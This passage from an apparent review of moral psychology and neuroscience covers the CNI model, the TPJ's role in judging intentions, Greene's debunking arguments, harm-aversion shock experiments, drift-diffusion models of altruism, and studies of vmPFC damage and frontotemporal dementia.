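The effects varied a great deal, mostly within studies, so an average near zero could result from real effects that cancel out. Deliberation might make some people more utilitarian and others less so, but that would be a different theory from the one Greene proposed. May and colleagues mention dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is intuitive and the deontological answer takes thought, which also suggests that there is no fixed link between type of verdict and type of process.

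### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

The trolley dilemmas would still be ambiguous even with better control of people's reasoning. The utilitarian answer is always to act, so a person who simply dislikes intervening will look like a deontologist. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews the CNI model, which measures three influences separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

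In the model, the consequences determine a person's answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability N. If neither does, the person prefers inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

To estimate the numbers, researchers present each dilemma in four versions. In one example, you run a hospital where a student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her, so a norm forbids giving it. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, so a norm requires you to help, although sending her might spread the virus. Each pair has one version in which the virus kills children and old people and one in which it only gives people stomach cramps. The probability of acting in each version is:

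- lethal drug, deadly virus: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- lethal drug, cramps: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- send her home, cramps: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- send her home, deadly virus: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Here are invented answers from two groups.

| Version | Group A would act | Group B would act |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal drug, deadly virus | 47% | 47% |
| Lethal drug, cramps | 17% | 37% |
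| Send her home, cramps | 75% | 56% |
| Send her home, deadly virus | 45% | 46% |

For group A, making the virus deadly raises support for the lethal drug from 17% to 47%, so C is 0.30. Action is the worse option both when she would be sent home with the deadly virus, which 45% support, and when she would be given the drug for a virus that causes cramps, which 17% support. Only the norm differs between these cases, so the 28-point gap equals (1 − C)N, or 0.70 × N, and N is 0.40. The 17% equals 0.70 × 0.60 × (1 − I), so I is about 0.60. The same steps for group B give a C of 0.10, an N of 0.10 and an I of about 0.54.

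A trolley experiment would have used only a scenario like the first version and found no difference between the groups. Yet group B is much more willing to kill a student to spare other people stomach cramps. Its members approve of the sacrifice mostly because neither the student's life nor the others' lives affect their answers much. This matters for studies of people with psychopathic traits, who tend to approve of more sacrifices.

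In practice, researchers use 24 or 48 dilemmas and a computer to find the best-fitting values. Because the model has four equations and three unknowns, it can fail to fit the data. It fits only if switching between the deadly virus and cramps shifts the answers by the same amount whichever norm applies. Gawronski and Ng report that the model has usually fitted adequately. When the same people took the test a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

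C and N therefore seem to measure something fairly stable about a person, which an approval rate for trolley dilemmas does less cleanly. But they only describe a pattern of answers. A low N could mean that someone lacks a feeling, does not know the norm, or knows it and does not care. The wording also affects the scores. The action in the first two versions is different from the action in the last two, and a reader who thinks the quarantine would hold anyway will look more sensitive to norms than she is.

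### How intention enters a judgement

In the virus and trolley dilemmas, we know exactly what the agent knows, but in ordinary life we often have to work out what someone was trying to do. A trustee who tries to empty a child's fund but mistypes the account number harms nobody, while one who follows the terms carefully but picks a bank that collapses may lose all the money. Most people would blame the would-be thief more.

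Liane Young and colleagues study how intentions affect moral judgement by varying belief and outcome separately. *How We Read People's Moral Minds* (Young, 2011) gives the example of a woman who puts white powder in a friend's coffee. If she believes the powder is poison but it is sugar, most people judge her act forbidden, although the friend is fine. If she believes it is sugar but it is poison, people judge the act more or less permissible, although the friend dies.

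The TPJ becomes more active when people judge failed attempts of this kind. May and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the detailed pattern of its activity predicted how differently individuals judged accidental and intentional harms. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that activity in the TPJ causes these judgements.

Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) disrupted the right TPJ with magnetic pulses to test whether it affects people's moral judgements, in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. In one experiment, volunteers received 25 minutes of stimulation and then rated acts from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In the other, they received half-second bursts as they made each judgement. In one scenario, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, but she gets across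 unharmed. People judged such failed attempts more permissible after stimulation of the right TPJ than after stimulation of a nearby area. According to MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*, judgements after stimulation of the nearby area were almost identical to those of people who had received no stimulation.

Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that stimulation biases moral judgements but does not completely reverse them. The result for failed attempts was significant at the 5% level, but the experiments had only eight and twelve participants, according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*. When an experiment compares eight people with themselves, the average shift must be at least 0.84 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts to be significant at that level on a conventional two-sided test. Because smaller shifts would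 be missed, experiments of this size tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any estimate of its size.

Later experiments partly support the 2010 finding. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, passed a weak electric current through the TPJ on both sides of the head. When the current was meant to dampen the right TPJ and excite the left, participants assigned less blame for failed attempts, as in 2010. The reverse arrangement increased blame for successful harms. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation sometimes mainly changes judgements of attempts and sometimes those of accidents. They suggest that the TPJ may contribute to judgement in more than one way, and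 that different experimental designs reveal different contributions.

*Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* combined single magnetic pulses with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A pulse to the right TPJ produced a larger response in the frontal lobes when people considered intentional harm than when they considered accidental harm. The difference appeared 20 to 65 milliseconds after the pulse and was greater in people who judged more harshly. Pulses to the left TPJ or to an area that handles touch did not produce this difference. The result begins to show how information about intentions might travel from one part of the brain to another, which neither the early scans nor the 2010 experiment could show.

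Judging people by their intentions depends on the vmPFC as well as the TPJ. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) reports that patients with vmPFC damage also judge mainly by outcomes and neglect intentions. One interpretation is that the TPJ helps to work out what the agent believed, and the vmPFC helps to determine how much that belief affects the judgement. If so, "emotional damage" would again be an incomplete description of these patients.

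### Whether different wrongs have different patterns

Intention matters more for some kinds of wrong than for others. May and colleagues note that many people think it wrong to sleep with a cousin even if neither person knows they are related. Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory holds that people have separate sets of intuitions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. If this is right, an account based on trolley dilemmas would cover only a small part of moral judgement.

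Frederic Hopp and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 by scanning 64 people as they judged short descriptions of these kinds of wrong and of breaches of convention. Areas that people use to think about other minds were more active for moral wrongs in general than for breaches of convention. But the researchers could distinguish the kinds of wrong by their detailed patterns of activity, which were spread across much of the cortex and varied with whether the volunteer was liberal or conservative.

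The brain's different responses to disloyalty and cruelty do not yet show that it judges them by different mechanisms. Stories about a burnt flag and a kicked dog differ both in what the reader pictures and in what makes the act wrong, and an analysis of patterns of brain activity could be detecting either difference. To tell which, an experimenter would need to disrupt a brain area and change judgements about one kind of wrong but not the others, as Young and colleagues did with failed attempts.

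### Whether the cause of an intuition can discredit it

In 2001, Greene et al. were careful to say that they had explained some moral judgements without showing any of them to be right or wrong. Greene later argued that the explanation does bear on which judgements we should trust. He set out his case in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) and *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). Applied to the footbridge, it runs roughly as follows:

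1. Whether people condemn the killing depends partly on whether the killer uses the force of his own muscles.
2. Whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch makes no moral difference in itself.
3. So the intuition against pushing responds partly to something that is morally irrelevant.
4. If an intuition responds to something morally irrelevant, we have reason to trust it less.
5. So we have reason to trust the intuition against pushing less.

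The evidence for the premise about muscles is fairly good. In an experiment Greene and colleagues published in 2009, about 30% of people approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge, but about 60% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. Greene also draws a much broader conclusion, that much deontological philosophy is an attempt to rationalise such automatic reactions. That conclusion needs evidence about many other intuitions, and about 40% of people objected even to the trapdoor.

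Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument doesn't depend on brain science. The premise that muscular force makes no moral difference is itself a moral claim, and we reach it by thinking about cases, just as deontologists reach theirs. Once we accept it, we have reason to discount any intuition that depends on muscular force, whether it comes from the amygdala or the dlPFC. Berker added that finding a fault in deontological intuitions isn't enough, because utilitarian intuitions might be just as faulty. For example, they might ignore things that do matter, such as how a death comes about.

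Greene accepts that no moral conclusion follows from scientific facts alone. But he argues that scientific facts and a moral premise that almost everyone accepts can together support a conclusion that many people would have resisted. For example, if researchers discovered that jurors were unknowingly treating defendants more harshly because of their race, we would have reason to distrust their verdicts, because almost everyone already agrees that race should not matter.

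This seems right, but researchers could discover the bias by comparing verdicts, without scanning jurors. The trapdoor experiment didn't need a scanner either. Berker's point still holds against the use of brain data, but not against the use of psychology.

Greene's second argument relies more heavily on dual-process theory. Automatic reactions work well when evolution, culture or personal experience has tuned them by trial and error. It would take what he calls a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable on new kinds of problem, such as climate change or distant poverty. In these cases, he says, we should rely more on controlled reasoning, which he expects to favour utilitarian conclusions.

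The advice to be wary of untrained reactions is sensible even if dual-process theory is wrong. But the step to utilitarianism depends on a link between controlled reasoning and utilitarian judgement, for which Rehren found little experimental support. May and colleagues also object that some dual-process theories make intuitions too rigid, because unconscious learning can keep changing them. In any case, Greene's argument gives us no reason to distrust the intuition that it is wrong for the trustee to steal the child's money, because people have had a very long time to learn that trustees should not do this.

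## Moral choice: how the brain weighs another's harm against one's own gain

Volunteers who judge trolley dilemmas lose nothing by either answer. Most ordinary temptations are more like a trustee's chance to take money from a child's fund, where doing the right thing means giving up a gain. To study such choices, researchers have to offer volunteers money and make someone else suffer if they take it, usually through electric shocks.

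### What people say and what they do

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 volunteers £20 each and introduced them to a stranger who was about to receive 20 shocks. Before each shock, the volunteer could pay part of £1 to weaken it or the full £1 to cancel it. A video link showed the stranger's hand reacting. At the end, the volunteer pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random factor of up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could leave with as much as £200. The stranger was really an accomplice of the experimenters, and the video was a recording of earlier shocks.

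Every volunteer kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people only read a description of the situation and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected volunteers to do less harm when the shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

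The difference between 100% and 7% is partly due to the choices the researchers offered. In the written version, people could either spend the whole £20 to prevent every shock or keep it all, and the average is consistent with two people keeping the money and the other 24 giving it up. The volunteers with real money made 20 separate decisions and could compromise on each one, so someone who kept only 50p would still count among the 100%. The averages are a fairer comparison, and the £11 gap between them is hard to explain by the format alone.

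A second experiment suggests that whether the money is real matters less than we might think. Fifteen people met the stranger, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. Another group made the same imaginary decisions without meeting anyone or feeling a shock, and they kept less, so contact with the victim seems to have made people more selfish. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that people who get only a bare description fall back on the rule against hurting others, because nothing makes the gain vivid. The sample shock may also have reassured those who felt it, since volunteers in the real version rated its pain at only 3.25 out of 10 on average. Either way, asking a one-line question is a poor way to find out what someone would do, though a detailed question may work quite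 well.

### The price of a stranger's pain

FeldmanHall and colleagues didn't ask what their volunteers would have paid to avoid the shocks themselves, so we can't tell a person who cares little about strangers from one who doesn't much mind shocks. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) offered people trades between money and shocks, with the shocks going either to themselves or to someone else. According to the University of Oxford, 80 pairs of adults took part. In each pair, one person was the decider and the other, who stayed anonymous, was the receiver.

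In an example from PsyPost, the decider chose between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. In half the choices the shocks would go to the decider, and in the other half to the receiver, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices. They kept all the decisions secret, so the decider had no reason to fear disapproval or revenge.

Crockett and colleagues then compared several formulas to see which best reproduced people's choices, and Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, set out the winner. Let Δm be the extra money that the more harmful option brings, and Δs the number of extra shocks. The value of choosing the harmful option is

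V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where κ (kappa) is the person's harm aversion. At κ = 0 only the money counts, and at κ = 1 only the shocks count. At κ = 0.5, one extra shock exactly cancels one extra pound. Each decider has two values of κ, one for their own pain and one for the receiver's. A second formula turns V into the probability of choosing the harmful option:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

If V is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option. The number β measures how closely choices follow V. Someone with a high β nearly always takes the option they value more, while someone with a β near zero chooses almost at random.

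Suppose, for illustration, that the harmful option brings £10 more and 10 more shocks, and β is 1. For a person with a κ of 0.3, the option's value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and they choose it about 98% of the time. For a person with a κ of 0.6, its value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and they choose it about 12% of the time. If the second person's β were 0.1 instead, they would choose it 45% of the time, even though they cared just as much about the pain. An experimenter who saw only a few of their choices could easily mistake this inconsistency for a lack of concern about the pain.

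We can also read κ as a price, because V is zero when Δm/Δs equals κ/(1 − κ), and this ratio is the least money a person will take for each extra shock. PsyPost reports that deciders gave up 20p on average to prevent a shock to themselves and 40p to prevent a shock to the receiver. Those prices correspond to a κ of about 0.17 for oneself and 0.29 for a stranger. Most people in the study put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, which Yu and colleagues call hyperaltruism. This is surprising because, under the usual theories of empathy and altruism, we value a stranger's welfare no more than our own, and often much less.

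This result is compatible with what FeldmanHall and colleagues found, because people can mind a stranger's pain more than their own and still allow it for a small sum. A person who wants at least 40p for a stranger's shock will accept £1, and in the earlier experiment each £1 might have turned into £10. The shocks were different, so the 40p figure can't be applied exactly to the earlier experiment.

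Hyperaltruism also appears in experiments where both the money and the shocks are imaginary. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* (2020) reports such an experiment, conducted online. People chose the less painful option 46% of the time when the shocks would go to someone else and 37% when the shocks would go to themselves. Like the second experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, this suggests that imaginary choices can be informative if the experimenter states the trade-off explicitly.

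Crockett and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits had a lower κ for both the receiver's pain and their own. A low κ for the receiver's pain therefore doesn't show that someone cares less about other people than about himself, because he may care less about shocks to anyone.

### Where the concern runs out

In the shock task, people show concern for a stranger only by giving up money to prevent pain. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) also asked people to accept pain so that a stranger could have money. Their 63 volunteers accepted or rejected 100 offers, each combining up to $2 with a shock of up to 8 on the volunteer's own 10-point pain scale. They went through the same offers four times, each time with a different arrangement of who would get the money and who would get the shock.

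People accepted fewer offers when they would get the money and the stranger would get the shock than when they would get both, which is hyperaltruism again. But they accepted the fewest when they would get the shock and the stranger would get the money. How much money people gave up to spare a stranger was unrelated to how willing they were to suffer so that a stranger could profit.

Volz and colleagues describe their volunteers as altruists with an egoistic bias, which is perhaps a little harsh. As they acknowledge, some moral philosophers regard suffering for another's benefit as admirable but not required, and few people would think they have a duty to accept a painful shock so that a stranger can have two dollars.

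Hyperaltruism also depends on what is at stake. *The emergence of hyper-altruistic behaviour in conflictual situations* (2015) reports that when people divided money and nobody faced any pain, only about one in six put a stranger's payoff above their own. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) reports that hyperaltruism vanished in the shock task when deciders could avoid a loss of money rather than make a gain. A person's κ therefore depends on the situation. For example, a trustee who would never take money from a child to get richer might take it to avoid losing her own house.

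### Whether the pain counts for more or the money for less

κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, so a difference in κ could come from how the decider values either one. Someone who demands twice as much money to shock a stranger as to shock herself might find the stranger's pain worse than her own. Or she might find money less attractive when it comes from hurting someone else, because she feels guilty or expects blame.

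Yu and colleagues describe a 2017 brain-scanning study in which Crockett and others tested these explanations. If hyperaltruistic people give more weight to the stranger's pain, the brain areas that respond to pain should react more strongly to it in them. If they give less weight to the money, the areas that respond to profit should react less to money earned by shocking the stranger.

The results favoured the second explanation. The dorsal (upper) striatum responded less to money from shocking the stranger than to money from shocking oneself, and the difference was greater in more hyperaltruistic people. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas that respond to pain, became active at the prospect of a shock to oneself and, less strongly, to the stranger. But the strength of those responses did not predict who was hyperaltruistic.

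The study also suggests how the brain might come to value money less when earning it hurts someone else. According to Volz and colleagues' summary, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobes, tracked the profit from harming others but not the profit from harming oneself. Its connection with the striatum also seemed to account for the striatum's weaker response to profit from harming others. This looks like the start of a mechanistic explanation, in which the prefrontal cortex reduces the striatum's response to profit depending on who gets hurt. But the evidence is all correlational, and the striatum might respond less because the person has already decided that the money isn't worth having.

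The finding about money is also stronger than the finding about pain, because the researchers scanned only 28 people and could have missed a fairly strong link in the pain data. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the correlation between hyperaltruism and the response to the stranger's pain relative to one's own was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.47.

In one arrangement of Volz and colleagues' experiment, the stranger got both the money and the shock, so nobody profited from anyone else's pain. People still accepted fewer of these offers than when they took both the money and the shock themselves. The number they accepted did not differ significantly from when they kept the money and the stranger was shocked. This suggests that hyperaltruism is not only a distaste for ill-gotten money. People may have cared more about the stranger's pain than their own, or they may have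 been careful because they didn't know how much pain the stranger could tolerate.

The experiment closest to the trustee's situation is about bribes. In *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders*, 39 people in a scanner decided whether to accept a share of someone else's winnings. Some offers were honest, and others were bribes from a person who had lied to win more. In half of the scenarios, taking the bribe also cost an innocent third party money. People accepted 83% of honest offers, 67% of bribes when no third party was involved, and 62% of bribes when a third party would lose money.

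In the model that best fitted their choices, people gave their own earnings a weight of about 16 if the money was honest and about 10 if it was a bribe. The model weighted the third party's loss separately. The anterior insula responded more strongly to the size of the profit when it came from a bribe, while activity in the right TPJ rose with the third party's loss. The vmPFC tracked the overall value. So people seem to value money less when it comes from a bribe, but they can also refuse it to spare the person who would lose. If the brain handles these two reasons in different places, two people could turn down the same bribe for different reasons, and brain scans might in principle show the difference. The briber and the third party were fictitious, however, so the experiment is a better guide to how people weigh such considerations than to how many bribes they would take.

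Profit also affects how people judge others. Yu and colleagues report that volunteers judging other people's decisions in the shock task assigned more blame if a decision caused more shocks and less if it brought in more money. Apparently people treat a large profit as a partial excuse, which is odd if they regard the money as tainted.

### Generosity as a noisy process

The harm-aversion model gives the probability of each choice, but it doesn't describe what happens while someone is deciding. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, used a drift-diffusion model to describe how people decide whether to give money. They scanned 51 men, each of whom had an anonymous partner in another room. In each of 180 rounds, the man chose between $50 each and an offer that gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. A computer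 carried out his choice with 60% probability and reversed it otherwise. At the end, the researchers paid out one randomly selected round.

The model treats each decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. At every step the total changes by

w_self × ($Self − 50) + w_other × ($Other − 50) + noise

where the dollar amounts are what the offer would give to the man and his partner, and the weights w measure how much each person's money matters to him. He accepts the offer if the total reaches an upper threshold and rejects it if the total reaches a lower one. The thresholds move towards each other as time passes, so even a difficult decision comes to an end.

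On average, the men gave their own money a weight of 0.006 and their partner's money a weight of 0.001. Suppose an average man could accept $40 for himself and $90 for his partner. Each step then moves the total by 0.006 × (−10) + 0.001 × 40 = −0.02, towards rejection. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the thresholds start only 0.23 from zero, so noise can carry the total to the upper threshold first. If the thresholds stayed fixed, he would accept a little under 30% of the time. The probability would then follow the same formula as in the shock task, with β equal to twice the height of the threshold divided by the variance of the noise, so a person who waited for more evidence would choose more consistently.

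Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's choices and used it to predict the rest. Across the men, predicted and actual generosity correlated at 0.94, so the model can predict new choices, at least in the same game.

This account also implies, awkwardly, that 49% of the men's generous choices were errors, compared with 10% of their selfish ones. They chose generously in 21% of rounds, but most of them cared much more about their own money, so they usually valued the selfish option more. When noise led them to choose the option they valued less, it was therefore usually the generous one.

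The reversals allowed Hutcherson and colleagues to test this. A man who has given money away by mistake should be relieved when the computer reverses his choice. The vmPFC did respond more favourably to reversals after generous choices than after selfish ones, and the difference was greater in men whose generous choices were more likely to be errors according to the model. But inferring relief from vmPFC activity is a reverse inference, and a man who gave deliberately might also be pleased, because he chose to be generous and still keeps the money.

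The figure of 49% also depends on how well the model captures what each man wanted. The model fitted the men's choices less well when an offer required a sacrifice from them, and any generosity it misses will look like error. Hutcherson and colleagues found that letting the weights depend on who came out ahead improved the fit for these offers, though they report that it did not change their main conclusions. Some generosity does seem to be accidental, but I would not put much trust in the exact share.

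Generous choices took an average of 2.30 seconds, compared with 2.13 seconds for selfish ones. Psychologists have often taken such delays as a sign that people must restrain a selfish impulse, and Crockett and colleagues likewise linked people's slower choices about others' pain to deliberation. In the drift-diffusion model, a man who favours himself is slower to give simply because the evidence for giving is weaker. If so, the delay should be smaller in more generous men, and it was. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (Teoh, Yao and colleagues, 2020) offers a similarly simple explanation of why people choose differently in a hurry, which is that they tend to look first at their own payoff. Response times alone are therefore weak evidence that automatic and controlled processes compete.

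The scans fitted the model fairly well. Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum rose with the money offered to the man, activity in the right TPJ rose with the money for his partner, and activity in the vmPFC rose with both. These findings give each region a role, although the evidence that the TPJ responded more to the partner's money than to the man's own was weak. The TPJ's response to the partner's money also complicates the idea that the TPJ is used to work out beliefs and intentions, because the partner's beliefs had no bearing on the choice.

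*A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism* (2023) used recordings of the brain's electrical activity to follow such decisions over time. The build-up of evidence late in the decision was similar in everyone. People differed earlier, when the brain first processed information about who would be better off. If the same is true of the trustees, they may reach their decisions in the same way, but after processing that information differently.

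### One way of deciding, different brain areas

The drift-diffusion model is not specific to morality. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018) applied it to food as well as to generosity, with weights for taste and health in place of weights for oneself and the other person. Joshua Greene and Liane Young think that the brain has few if any mechanisms that serve only morality. In their view, moral thought draws on general systems for valuing outcomes, understanding other minds and applying rules, and we call the result moral for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. They compare morality to vehicles, which we group by purpose even though they may run on pedals, sails or nuclear reactors.

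Experiments that compared moral with non-moral tasks gave conflicting results. Some found more activity in areas such as the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) when people made moral decisions than when they judged facts or grammar, and others found less. The tasks usually also differed in what people saw and how hard they had to think, so it was unclear whether the moral content caused the differences in brain activity.

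In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by using the same pictures for both tasks. Their 53 volunteers first rated 73 pictures of social situations, including robberies and sports matches, for how serious a moral violation each one showed and how much of a grey background it covered. They then saw the pictures in pairs in the scanner, and chose the one with the worse violation in some blocks and the one that covered more of the background in others. The researchers made some pairs easy and others hard by varying how much the two pictures differed in seriousness or size.

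The same drift-diffusion model best fit both tasks. Evidence built up faster when the pictures differed more, and people who were cautious in one task tended to be cautious in the other (the correlation between their thresholds was 0.54). But no brain area responded significantly to difficulty in both tasks. As the moral comparisons became harder, activity increased in the rear part of the right TPJ, the dlPFC and an area at the top of the inner surface of the frontal lobes. As the size comparisons became harder, activity increased in visual areas and decreased in the left TPJ and the front part of the right TPJ. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain processes moral conflict in a distinct way, as we might expect if living in groups shaped its evolution.

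The results illustrate Marr's levels well, since one procedure seems to run on different tissue depending on the problem. They are weaker evidence for a system specific to morality. To decide which of two pictures shows the worse act, a person has to work out what the people in them are doing and why, which isn't necessary when comparing the pictures' sizes. Zhu and colleagues avoided social comparisons, such as judging the gender or race of a face, out of a reasonable worry that these might also prompt moral thoughts. Without such comparisons, however, it remains unclear whether the areas responded to morality or to people.

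The volunteers also had nothing to gain from either answer, and nobody suffered as a result. In this report's terms, they were making moral judgements, not moral choices, which may be why the vmPFC and striatum showed no clear response. Those areas might still matter when someone has to weigh a stranger's pain against £10.

Greene and Young could accept all of these findings. They claim only that the areas involved in moral tasks also have other uses, which allows different tasks to use different areas. People use the TPJ, for example, to think about other minds whether or not anyone has done wrong. Stronger evidence against them would be an area that responds when people compare two wrongs but not when they compare, say, two embarrassing mistakes.

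## What happens to moral choice when the brain is damaged, stimulated or drugged

Studies of brain injuries, electrical stimulation and drugs can show what affects people's choices, which scans alone cannot do. But researchers also need to know exactly what has changed. If a trustee starts stealing from a child's fund after a brain injury, she might care less about the child, or she might care less about everything, including prison. The most useful studies therefore measure what people do for themselves as well as what they do for others.

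### Working for others after damage to the vmPFC

Most studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) describe single cases or groups of fewer than ten. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 2024) tested 25 such patients, 15 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 with no brain damage. Each person made 150 choices between resting, which earned one credit, and squeezing a hand grip, which earned up to ten. The squeeze required between 30% and 70% of the person's maximum force. The credits were worth money, and in half of the rounds the money was for a stranger, of whom participants had seen only a gloved hand.

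In games where people share money, a patient who gives little away may care less about the other player or more about money. Lockwood and colleagues could separate these explanations by having patients squeeze a grip instead, because they could also check how hard the same patient would squeeze for her own reward.

The vmPFC patients were about as willing as everyone else to work for themselves, but less willing to work for the stranger. Their odds of accepting an offer on the stranger's behalf were 0.33 times those of healthy people and 0.23 times those of patients with other damage. If healthy people accepted such an offer 80% of the time, the vmPFC patients would accept it 57% of the time. Even when the vmPFC patients agreed to help, they sometimes didn't squeeze hard enough. They succeeded in 95% of their attempts for themselves and 87% for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded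 in 98% and 97%.

In the model that best fitted the choices, the value of a reward falls by K times the square of the effort required. Each person has one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. Compared with patients who had other damage, the vmPFC patients had a K 2.18 times as high for the stranger's rewards but only 1.02 times as high for their own. So the damage seems to have made them less willing to work for a stranger's reward, without making them lazier in general.

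The results at different effort levels fit this account less well. Over both kinds of round together, the vmPFC patients accepted 81% of the easiest offers and healthy people 92%, but at the hardest level the groups accepted almost the same share (63% and 64%). If effort for a stranger simply deterred the patients more, the gap should be widest at the hardest level. The differences in willingness to help were also only just significant (p = 0.034 and p = 0.029). Lockwood and colleagues did not preregister the study, and the experimenters knew who had brain damage.

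The location of the damage within the vmPFC also mattered. Patients with damage on its inner (medial) surface were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Damage further to the side (lateral) had the opposite effect, but only compared with other vmPFC patients, so we can't conclude that losing this tissue makes anyone kinder than they were before. Lockwood and colleagues caution against sharply separating the two regions. Still, if neighbouring parts of the vmPFC affect choices in opposite ways, it is too simple to say that the vmPFC supports concern for others.

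### Choosing to empathise

Since the 19th century, doctors have described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) who seem indifferent to other people's feelings. In *Brain damage linked to "pseudopsychopathy" may not reduce the will to empathize*, the psychologist Julian Scheffer told Dolan (2026) that such patients might be either unwilling to empathise or unable to. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are unwilling, using 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people.

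In one task, people chose 40 times between describing how a child refugee in a photograph looked and focusing on what the child felt. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) chose the feelings 47% of the time, patients with other brain damage 44% and healthy people 37%. In a second task, people chose between reporting their own reaction to a picture and imagining someone else's. All three groups chose the other person's reaction about a third of the time. Scheffer and colleagues had predicted that the vmPFC patients would choose empathy less often. In a companion study, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, people with damage to the amygdala also chose empathy about as often as the comparison groups.

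The study had so few patients that it could have missed a substantial difference. Judging by the averages and spreads in the first task, the vmPFC patients' true rate could be from about 8 percentage points below that of healthy people to 28 points above it. A severe loss of interest in other people's feelings is therefore unlikely, at least in a laboratory, but a mild one is possible.

These results are compatible with those of Lockwood and colleagues because the tasks differed. Concentrating on a refugee's feelings took about as long as describing her clothes, and it didn't help her. In the grip task, patients had to strain to earn money for a stranger whose feelings were never mentioned. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that vmPFC patients may be as willing as anyone to empathise, but may lack the bodily reaction that normally leads people who empathise to help. A trustee with this damage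 might readily imagine the child's disappointment and still fail to protect the fund.

An earlier experiment supports this suggestion. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel, 2018), people overheard their partner talking about a personal tragedy before playing a game in which they divided money. People in the comparison groups offered more to a partner they believed was suffering, but vmPFC patients did not. Giving the same patients both the empathy task and the grip task would test the suggestion more directly.

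### Harm aversion in dementia

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and many people with it begin to lie, steal or become aggressive. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025), Phan, Lee and colleagues gave the shock task to 23 people with this disease and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. To protect the patients, the researchers delivered no shocks and did not pretend that they would.

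After adjustment for age, sex and general cognitive ability, harm aversion (κ) for the other person's pain was 0.33 lower in the frontotemporal group, a big difference on a scale from 0 to 1. But κ for the patients' own pain was lower by almost as much, 0.32. Unlike the vmPFC patients in the hand-grip task, these patients seem to have become less concerned about anyone's pain, or keener on money.

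Across all 43 patients, a lower κ for the other person's pain was associated with more rule-breaking, such as theft, but not with more aggression. Relatives and others who knew the patients well reported these behaviours, and also rated patients with a lower κ as more callous and less concerned about others. κ for the patient's own pain had no significant link with rule-breaking, but the links for the two kinds of κ did not differ significantly when Phan and colleagues compared them directly. The results therefore don't show that only indifference to others leads people to break rules.

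Patients with a lower κ for the other person's pain also had thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. This agrees with the research on focal damage, but it is weaker evidence of cause because dementia affects many areas at once. Combining the two diseases in one analysis also makes the cause harder to identify, because people with frontotemporal dementia had a lower κ and behaved worse, and another effect of the disease could have caused both. But a low κ was still linked to callousness among the frontotemporal patients alone.

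### Crimes that begin after a brain injury

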